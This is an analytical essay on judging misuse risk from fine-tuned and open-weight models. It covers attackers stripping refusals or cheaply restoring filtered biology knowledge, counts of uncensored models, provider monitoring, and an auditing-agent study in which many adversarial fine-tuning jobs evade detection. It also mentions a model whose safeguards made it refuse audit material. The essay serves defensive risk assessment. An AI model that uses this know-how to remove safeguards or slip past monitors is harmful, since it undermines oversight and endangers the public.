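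The biggest gap is that, as METR notes, OpenAI didn't ask whether someone with more resources than its assumed adversary could make gpt-oss more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own reasons, perhaps harmless ones, and then publishes the new weights. A criminal with little money could then start from that model instead of OpenAI's, and would benefit from retraining that the test assumed they couldn't do.

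The review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its text. METR says its conclusions didn't change, although at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. That limit is sensible for a company with a release date, but attackers who have downloaded the weights can keep working on the model for as long as they want.

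Wallace and colleagues give further reasons why their estimate may be too low. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, though other researchers had got better results by having a model delegate work to several assistants. They didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

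Other features of the study raise the estimate. Few criminals have OpenAI's training software or staff, and building some of the biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The result is therefore best read as an estimate for one kind of actor, probably too high for a lone amateur and possibly too low for a government laboratory.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that assessors' assumptions about the threat actor are routinely implicit or inconsistent. It proposes that they fix six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. OpenAI's description covers skill and money well but includes little about time. A reviewer can use the list to find which attributes an assessment leaves unspecified. If the assessor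 changed the actor after seeing the results, the estimate deserves much less trust.

Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. This asymmetry matters when someone proposes lowering an estimate. If testers got a fine-tuned model to do something dangerous, the model has that capability, even if their methods were pessimistic. If they failed, the model may lack the capability, or they may just not have found a way to elicit it.

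### Whether a developer can lower the worst case

Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising counterexample to the claim that worst-case testing treats all models alike. If that claim were true, no design choice a developer made would change a model's result.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining data. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

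The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text (a token is a word or part of a word) over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times longer than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of those other methods. The encyclopedia result is useful to a reviewer worried about accidental damage by customers.

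Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer, it answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no model they tested withstood the supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

Later studies have mostly strengthened the case that training choices affect how hard a model is to corrupt:

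- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. To restore its medical ability, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as for a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.
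- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method that confines knowledge of a subject to one part of the weights, so that the developer can delete that part. A model treated this way took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as a strictly filtered one.
- *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppresses the unwanted subject. In a model with 113 million parameters, suppression made the subject harder to restore by fine-tuning even without filtering. Adding filtering gave a substantially better trade-off between that protection and the model's general performance.

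These are small models, and the last two results use general biology and medicine as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. *DETER* warns that its trends may not carry over to hazardous capabilities or larger models.

A harder problem is that the protection can be cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100, since a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps takes around ten hours on one high-end chip. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on the removed data. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which has three billion parameters. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation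 Models* describes a similar weakness in open models of DNA and proteins, where knowledge that developers meant to exclude could remain in the model and be recovered with common techniques.

An $80 obstacle would hardly hinder the attacker OpenAI assumes, who has a million dollars or more. A worst-case test with that attacker could give a filtered model and an unfiltered one almost the same score. The scores might differ considerably with a less capable attacker, because running the job takes skill as well as money. This is one of the few places where the choice of attacker determines whether the objection holds.

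Data may be a better barrier than computing power. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Maiwald and colleagues think this is reasonable for protein sequences, most of which are public, but say it may not hold in other fields. They also found that their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family, so withholding those examples from the public could help. Casper and colleagues consider it unsettled how much the need for data would limit attackers.

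It is also unclear what happens at the scale of frontier models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models took more fine-tuning to restore, even as a share of their original training, and suggest that the amount required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. The two teams used different kinds of model and different subjects, and neither tested models with more than three billion parameters.

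OpenAI got a discouraging result with gpt-oss. Before pretraining, the company had cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which matched gpt-oss on general benchmarks but hadn't undergone the same data reduction. If the reduction had worked, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but the two models performed about equally.

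Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective and suggest that the details of implementation matter. The amount of data removed seems especially relevant, because a large model can learn a fact from the copies that remain after a dataset is halved. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. OpenAI had also applied a separate filter for hazardous material, carried over from GPT-4o, but the comparison with o4-mini tested the halving and provides little evidence about that filter. The result therefore doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it does show that a developer can truthfully report having reduced dangerous training data and still have a model whose worst case is no better.

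When a developer asks for a lower estimate because it filtered its training data, the reviewer should look for a capability score taken after someone tried to restore the missing knowledge with the budget and data that the assessment assumes an attacker has. Even a detailed description of the filter can't replace this test. If the filtered model still scores lower, the estimate should include the reduction.

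## Estimate how likely the worst variant is and how much harm it adds

A capability score from a fine-tuned model shows what an attacker could do with it. It doesn't measure how many people would try, how much damage each success would do, or how well the attackers would have done with another tool. Someone defending a model can therefore object that a dangerous variant could exist without being likely to cause harm. How much this objection should lower a risk estimate depends mostly on what other tools attackers have.

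The objection fits the usual definition of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, follows NIST and defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how large its consequences would be. By that definition, the same weights can become more or less risky as the conditions of their use change.

### A formula for added harm

The harm that a variant adds in a year is

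$$H = N \times (p_v - p_a) \times S$$

Here N is the number of attempts, p_v is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the worst-case variant, p_a is the chance that it succeeds with the best alternative, and S is the harm from one success. The best alternative might be another model, a search engine or a textbook.

Suppose 200 people a year attempt some crime, and each has a 0.5% chance of success with the variant and a 0.4% chance without it. The variant then raises the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 1.0 a year. If each success does $10 million of damage, the variant adds $2 million of expected harm a year. An assessor who ignored the crimes that would succeed without it would put the added harm at $10 million.

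The result changes a great deal if the alternative is weaker:

| Chance with the best alternative | Successes without the variant | Successes with it | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The objection reduces the estimate by four-fifths in the first row and by a tenth in the last. A reviewer who accepts the objection without asking about the alternative could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

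Assessors should state the result as a number of successes or deaths, because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Subtracting one small number from another also magnifies errors. If each of the two chances in the first row could be off by 0.1 percentage points, the gap between them could be anywhere from zero to 0.3 points, and the variant could add between 0 and 0.6 successes. An assessor who reports 0.2 without that range overstates how precise the estimate is.

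The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which may not hold if the variant is easy to use or widely publicized. If it attracts another 100 people, there are 300 attempts at a 0.5% success rate instead of 200 at 0.4%, and the expected number of added successes rises from 0.2 to 0.7. A reviewer should check whether the assessor considered these extra attempts, since critics of worst-case testing tend to focus on the alternative.

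Real data for these estimates is hard to get. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and then estimating how much the models add. At least one expert in the relevant field reviews each scenario. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but it produces numbers that other people can dispute.

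The best alternative to a closed model is often an open-weight one. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed models. So any advantage an attacker gets from fine-tuning a leading closed model probably won't last long, though it could be large in the meantime.

The assessor should also measure the alternative at its worst, which OpenAI didn't do for gpt-oss's rivals. Otherwise the estimate of p_a will be too low and the estimate of added harm too high.

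### The argument that safety depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

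They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarize true news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

If the released model already writes the email, the best alternative to the stripped model is the original, and the gap between p_v and p_a is close to zero. A reviewer should therefore give the removal of refusals very little weight when a crime needs only innocent-looking requests. Fine-tuning that makes the model better at the task still counts, because it raises p_v however innocent the requests look.

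The biological example has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about creating pathogens was easy to find online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the weapon. They conceded that AI might help with those steps too. This point was minor in 2024, but GPT-5.5's results on SecureBio's tests make it important. An assessor can no longer assume that a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a web search would, though a high score isn't the probability of an attack, because an attacker still needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

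Narayanan and Kapoor exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, especially for open weights, since the developer only ever controlled the model.

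The essay recommends that testers stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes", and instead try to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. This isn't an argument against worst-case testing, because malicious fine-tuning is a good way to find that out.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the importance of context in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas because people and organizations have to adopt it, sometimes after changing their structures, norms or laws. This is a good reason not to assume that every new capability leads to an attack within weeks. But its examples include software that institutions use to predict crime or child maltreatment when making decisions about people, and criminals have far fewer procedures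 to change than institutions do.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the risk, large or small, that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it and works through two cases.

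| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or governments look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already existed, and one bot had produced over 100,000 images |
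| 3. Describe existing defenses | Layered security, patches, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models can depict specific people, non-experts can use them, and there are real victims |
| 5. Consider new defenses | Defenders can use the same models | Containing the general models isn't feasible, but restricting specially tailored ones is |
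| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already in circulation will stay there |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Peter Henderson, who worked on the 2023 fine-tuning experiment, also co-wrote this paper, which cites the experiment as a reason not to assume that closed releases are intrinsically safer.

Marginal analysis doesn't always produce a lower estimate. In the case about images, fine-tuning makes the danger new. Photo editors already existed, but a model fine-tuned on pictures of one person gave people without editing skills an ability they hadn't had before.

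The low rating for software flaws depends on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption, in the last step, that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful because models have become much better at attacking software, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Kimi K3's exploits show. Defenders have these models too, so the balance may not have moved toward attackers. But a reviewer shouldn't rely on a 2024 analysis to accept a "low" rating in a current assessment.

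Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They said this didn't make those studies wrong. An incomplete analysis doesn't establish whether open models add risk, and people who cite the paper to dismiss a risk estimate sometimes need to make that clear.

The paper also acknowledges that the six steps provide no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and can't account for threats nobody has thought of yet.

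### Why rare skills protect less than they seem to

An assessor might reason that few people can make the worst variant, and so keep N small. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know who can modify a model and who can use the result. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made bypass tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server's worth of computing power and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
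- Professional teams have the engineering capacity to fine-tune a model fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

The types aren't independent. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team or a well-resourced actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. In that case, N should include everyone who would use the variant, even though only a few people could have made it.

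A short calculation shows how little protection rarity gives. If m people can make the variant and each has a probability q of publishing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

If 1,000 people can make the variant and each independently has a 0.5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 20 such people, it is under 10%. The skill required therefore protects against a variant only when very few people have it, which is not the case for a variant that any competent hobbyist can make.

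People already publish many models without refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, that someone had intentionally stripped of safeguards. At least 1,055 accounts published these originals between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people compressed and repackaged them to run on ordinary computers, producing another 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 for each original.

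The copies make the supply hard to shut off. One account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but downstream copies stayed available. Making new originals has also become easier. A tool that appeared in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, and output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338.

10a Labs counted repositories, and several repositories can hold the same weights, so its figures may count some variants more than once. A language model sorted the results in a single pass, and nobody measured how often it was wrong. Even a large error would leave far more published variants than an attacker needs.

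The evidence mainly concerns refusals, and a reviewer shouldn't extend it to every kind of variant. Removing refusals is cheap, and many people who do it have no interest in crime. A variant with expensive biology training would need a maker who had money and expertise and was willing to give the work away. METR's hypothetical biology start-up would be such a maker, but there is no comparable record of a real one. The assessor should therefore assume that everyone can get a model with its refusals removed, but can assume far fewer users for a million-dollar variant if they explain why nobody would publish or leak it.

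A model's size also affects who can run it. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. An ordinary user who downloads a stripped version of one of the largest models may have to pay someone else to run it.

### When small additions become a large risk

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

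In the example with 200 attempts, suppose that the tools of 2023 gave each attacker a 0.1% chance of success. The variant adds 0.2 successes a year compared with today's alternative, which gives each attacker a 0.4% chance, and 0.8 compared with the 2023 tools. Both figures are correct, but either is of little use to a reader who isn't told the baseline.

A baseline that moves with each release hides growth. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk 5% above the last, the total increase is

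$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. Starting from 0.8 successes a year, the first release adds 0.04 and the tenth adds about 0.06, and no reviewer would be likely to block either. By the end there are 1.3 successes a year. A developer could also divide one large step into ten small ones and pass a marginal test every time without making the final model any safer.

Tse and colleagues, who recommend marginal analysis alongside worst-case testing, acknowledge this problem and advise developers to periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed what they should release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that companies that compare new models with earlier AI, rather than with people working without AI, may gradually come to treat intolerable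 risks as normal. The remedy is to keep one baseline fixed and report the total risk alongside the added risk.

#### Using a competitor's model as the baseline

In the Centre for the Governance of AI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure. It is easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and data on them is scarce. But they have doubts about companies using a competitor's model as the baseline. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks did this, explicitly or implicitly.

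Meta's framework applies a strict version of this idea, in which a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not happen without that particular model. Taken literally, this rule means that if two equally dangerous models were released on the same day, neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

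They describe three conditions under which matching a competitor's weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

1. Attackers know about the competitor's model.
2. Attackers can switch to it easily.
3. Attackers gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. The same conditions apply to p_a in the formula. The relevant alternative is the one attackers would use, which may be worse than the best one in existence. A famous model with a simple interface can add risk even if a more dangerous model exists in an obscure repository. A developer who cites an alternative to lower an estimate should have to show that attackers know about it and can run it.

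The choice of baseline can also reward bad behavior. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors, each might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It also raises the question of whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. If it does, a company can use its last release to help justify its next one.

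#### Whether marginal reasoning is acceptable at all

A more radical, moral argument is that people generally can't justify endangering others by pointing out that someone else already does. A laboratory whose poor containment could start a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory's containment is equally poor. Williams and colleagues make a related point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They note an exception in biosecurity, where regulators may see little added risk in one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already study, though those laboratories work under strict oversight.

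Even if the moral argument is right and there are only a few leading developers, the risk each one adds can be small. Suppose three similar models are available, and an attacker who tries them all has an independent 50% chance of success with each. One model gives a 50% chance of at least one success, two give 75%, and three give 87.5%, so withdrawing any one of the three would lower the risk by only 12.5 points. Adding up that reduction for all three developers gives 37.5 points, which leaves 50 of the 87.5 points out of every developer's marginal estimate. If the models have similar weaknesses, an attacker who fails with one will probably fail with the others, and each model adds even less.

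A small marginal figure therefore need not be an evasion, since one developer acting alone may be able to change very little. But the figure can't show whether the overall situation is acceptable, because the three developers in the example could together remove the whole 87.5 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position, accepting marginal comparisons as useful but denying that an existing unmitigated risk is enough to excuse another.

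The right figure therefore depends on the decision. A reviewer judging whether one release or one fine-tuning service will make things worse should use the marginal figure, and should lower the estimate if it ignored a good alternative. If a regulator is deciding how much risk from all models to tolerate, the reviewer should leave the total as it is.

### What people have done with modified models

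Serious harm from modified models is most clearly documented for abusive images. Casper and colleagues report that open-weight image generators modified after release have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material of children. This is what we would expect from Kapoor and colleagues' case about altered images.

There is a lot of evidence that people use language model variants without proper safeguards, but much less evidence about the consequences. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how models on Hugging Face descended from one another and used these connections to identify 11,598 models without proper safeguards. All 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored. Twenty-five of the models identified had more than a million downloads each.

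The most popular model on that list, with over 19 million downloads, is a poor example of tampering. Its developer published it as a base model without moderation, so nobody had to remove anything. Download counts also don't measure the number of people, since one person or an automated system can download the same file many times. The totals show that such models are popular and easy to find, but they don't give a value for N.

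Applications are better evidence of what people want the models for. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, 229 open-source applications, and 32 listings on three underground forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. On the forums, experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts, which is a small example of skilled actors passing their abilities on to ordinary users.

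10a Labs later found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Its classifier labeled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. The applications included 257 cybersecurity tools, which defenders might also use, and nine programs built specifically to generate malware.

The nine malware generators and the cybersecurity tools were conventional applications built on existing models. Their makers supplied the malicious part through prompts, connected tools and interface design, without further training. This suggests a model with its refusals removed is a more realistic worst case for everyday cybercrime than one with a million dollars of specialist training. New applications also increased when the models became easy to install, several months before the surge in stripped originals, so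 ease of use probably affects N more than the number of variants does.

Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and so lower the skill an attacker needs. It doesn't identify the models behind those tools, so the models may or may not be fine-tuned variants.

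All this is good evidence that N is well above zero for fraud, hacking and abusive content, but weaker evidence about the gap between p_v and p_a. A criminal who writes malware with a stripped model might have done just as well with an older tool, and a count of applications can't show whether that's true. To estimate the gap, an assessor would need to compare similar people attempting the same task with and without the variant.

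### What a lack of recorded harm can show

Nobody has linked a mass-casualty attack to a particular fine-tuned model. How much this should lower an estimate of harm depends on how many such attacks the estimate predicted.

With 200 attempts a year and a 0.5% chance of success, an assessor should expect one success a year on average. The probability of a year with none is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

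With the alternative's 0.4% chance, the probability of a year with no successes is about 0.45. Such a year is therefore almost as likely with the variant as without it, so a reviewer can learn very little from it about the difference. If investigators recognize only half of the successes as involving the model, the probability of a year with no recorded success rises to about 0.61, even though the variant is just as dangerous.

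A record with no successes can rule out high estimates. If an assessor had predicted ten recorded successes a year, a year with none would be very strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, and the reviewer should lower the estimate a lot. Five years with none would also be strong evidence against an estimate of one a year, if the model and the number of attempts had stayed about the same. They rarely do, because someone can fine-tune a newer and more capable model the week it comes out.

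The record is also incomplete. Casper and colleagues explain that researchers struggle to track how open-weight models spread and what people do with them, because use is so decentralized. The studies by Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs covered public repositories, web services and a few forums, so they would miss someone using a private computer to plan a biological attack.

Even in a complete record, an absence of incidents could mean that the variant doesn't help (p_v is low) or that nobody capable has tried (N is low). A low N could rise quickly if a motivated group took an interest, whereas a low p_v would protect against that group too. An assessor who cites the absence of incidents should say how many the original estimate predicted over the same period and how likely investigators were to notice them. Without both numbers, a reviewer has no basis for reducing the estimate.

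## Decide how much credit monitoring and revocation deserve

A provider that hosts fine-tuned models can refuse a training job, watch how a customer uses the result, and switch the model off. The objection that assessors ignore these powers is valid against the strict standard, so a reviewer should be willing to lower an estimate made under that standard when the model is hosted. How far to lower it depends on how often the provider's controls stop a malicious customer, and whether they do so before the customer gets what they wanted.

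### The checks on a hosted fine-tuning job

Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software screens the customer's training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.

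A second check follows training. Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model, scores the answers in the same four categories, and blocks deployment if too many are harmful. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes a similar test in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold.

None of Microsoft's four categories specifically covers biological weapons or computer intrusion. The closest of OpenAI's 13 is "illicit", which covers instructions for illicit acts in general and has shoplifting as its example. If the assessment concerns help with making a pathogen, passing tests for hate speech and self-harm gives the reviewer no reason to lower the estimate.

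Once the customer starts using the model, filters check each request and response. By default, Microsoft sets the severity threshold at medium for the same four categories and also looks for jailbreak attempts. Customers can reconfigure these filters, so an assessor who tests the default settings may be testing stronger protection than some customers have.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, while filters check one at a time. Microsoft scores each customer's activity by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it looks deliberate. An AI model then reviews the flagged exchanges, and an employee may review them if the model's confidence is too low. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to opt out of human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when they do.

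The last control is revocation. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before it suspends access. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that sort requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. It can also block a single end user of a customer's product if the customer labels its users with identifiers, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says people can appeal.

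The seven-day process may not cover fine-tuned models. OpenAI describes it for GPT-5 onward, but the models it lists for supervised fine-tuning all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. The company says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but for details it refers developers to the 13-category test, which happens before deployment. A reviewer shouldn't credit a fine-tuning service with monitoring that the provider has documented only for other models.

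A developer that publishes its weights keeps none of these controls. A company that hosts an open-weight model can run its own filters, but customers who dislike them can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use. He or she finds that fine-tuning removes the protections inside a model, while controls outside it can persist as long as a platform runs the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts current safeguards into five kinds, two of which, monitoring and access control, operate at deployment. These are the two for which a hosted service might deserve credit that an open-weight release doesn't.

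Ansari found that a major provider already has the basic technology in production for 15 of the 20 mechanisms. That rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari assessed resistance to attack separately and judged no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A reviewer needs evidence that a control works before lowering a risk estimate. For fine-tuning jobs, the most detailed evidence comes from an experiment with AI auditors.

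### The auditing-agent study

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could spot a malicious fine-tuning job before the provider released the model. Screening the training data alone misses some harmful jobs, so they gave the agent the original and fine-tuned models as well as the customer's dataset. The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to both models, and write and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, adapting it to the job if necessary. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

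The researchers made 13 fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial, reproduced from published attacks, and had got past the defenses in place at the time. The other five were benign, including one trained on the Alpaca dataset and one on Kashmiri text. The auditing agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. The researchers avoided Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, and the whole study included more than 1,400 audits.

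The table shows the share of adversarial audits that ended in an alarm. Each column is for a fixed false positive rate, the share of audits of benign models that ended in an alarm.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
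| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and questions, after reading ten earlier audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

There were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. For one alarm in 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, but these trials weren't independent because the agent audited five models 20 times each. A cutoff strict enough to avoid that one false alarm would have reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The result in the last row looks more reliable. With fewer tools, an auditor that read ten earlier audits before doing its own caught nearly half of the adversarial jobs with no false alarms.

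Some of the high scores for benign models were reasonable. Fine-tuning on harmless data had slightly weakened some models' refusals, and the agent correctly detected that they had become less safe, though the imaginary customers had done nothing wrong.

Cost is a weak reason not to audit fine-tuning jobs. With the simplest useful set of tools, an audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning job cost $120 on average. Auditing one job eleven times would add about a tenth to its cost.

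Egler and colleagues write that attackers can still frequently get past the detector, which needs more work before providers can rely on it. Their own attempts to mislead the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Models have also improved a great deal since Sonnet 4, which could help both auditors and attackers, so the 56% figure may not hold for a service running today.

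A later method needs access to the weights, which a host has. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its training taught it. They ran it five times on each of nine covertly malicious models, counting a run as a success if any of five guesses was right. The method identified the hidden behavior in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. Because all nine models were malicious, the test doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag honest customers' models.

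### Half of the attackers caught, and a thousand false alarms

Honest customers vastly outnumber attackers, which affects how useful a given detection rate is in practice. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, 20 of them malicious, and its auditor catches half of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These figures are assumptions chosen to resemble the study's result.

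| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Honest jobs | about 1,000 | about 98,980 | 99,980 |

Ten malicious jobs are caught, ten pass, and about 1,000 honest customers come under suspicion. If π is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged job is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0002 \times 0.5}{0.0002 \times 0.5 + 0.9998 \times 0.01} \approx 0.01$$

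Only about one flag in a hundred catches an attacker. A provider that banned everyone its auditor flagged would lose about a hundred honest customers for each attacker it stopped, so someone has to recheck the flagged jobs. At two hours each, that takes about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. If the false positive rate is actually 5%, it takes five people. A large company can afford to staff either level of review.

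The second look also makes mistakes. If it confirms nine of the ten malicious jobs and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones, the provider bans nine attackers and ten honest customers. Eleven of the 20 attackers still get their models, so the provider deserves credit for stopping 45% of attackers, a little less than the auditor's detection rate.

Even that assumes each attacker tries only once. If people can return under a new name, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of detection, 87.5% of those who try three times get through at least once.

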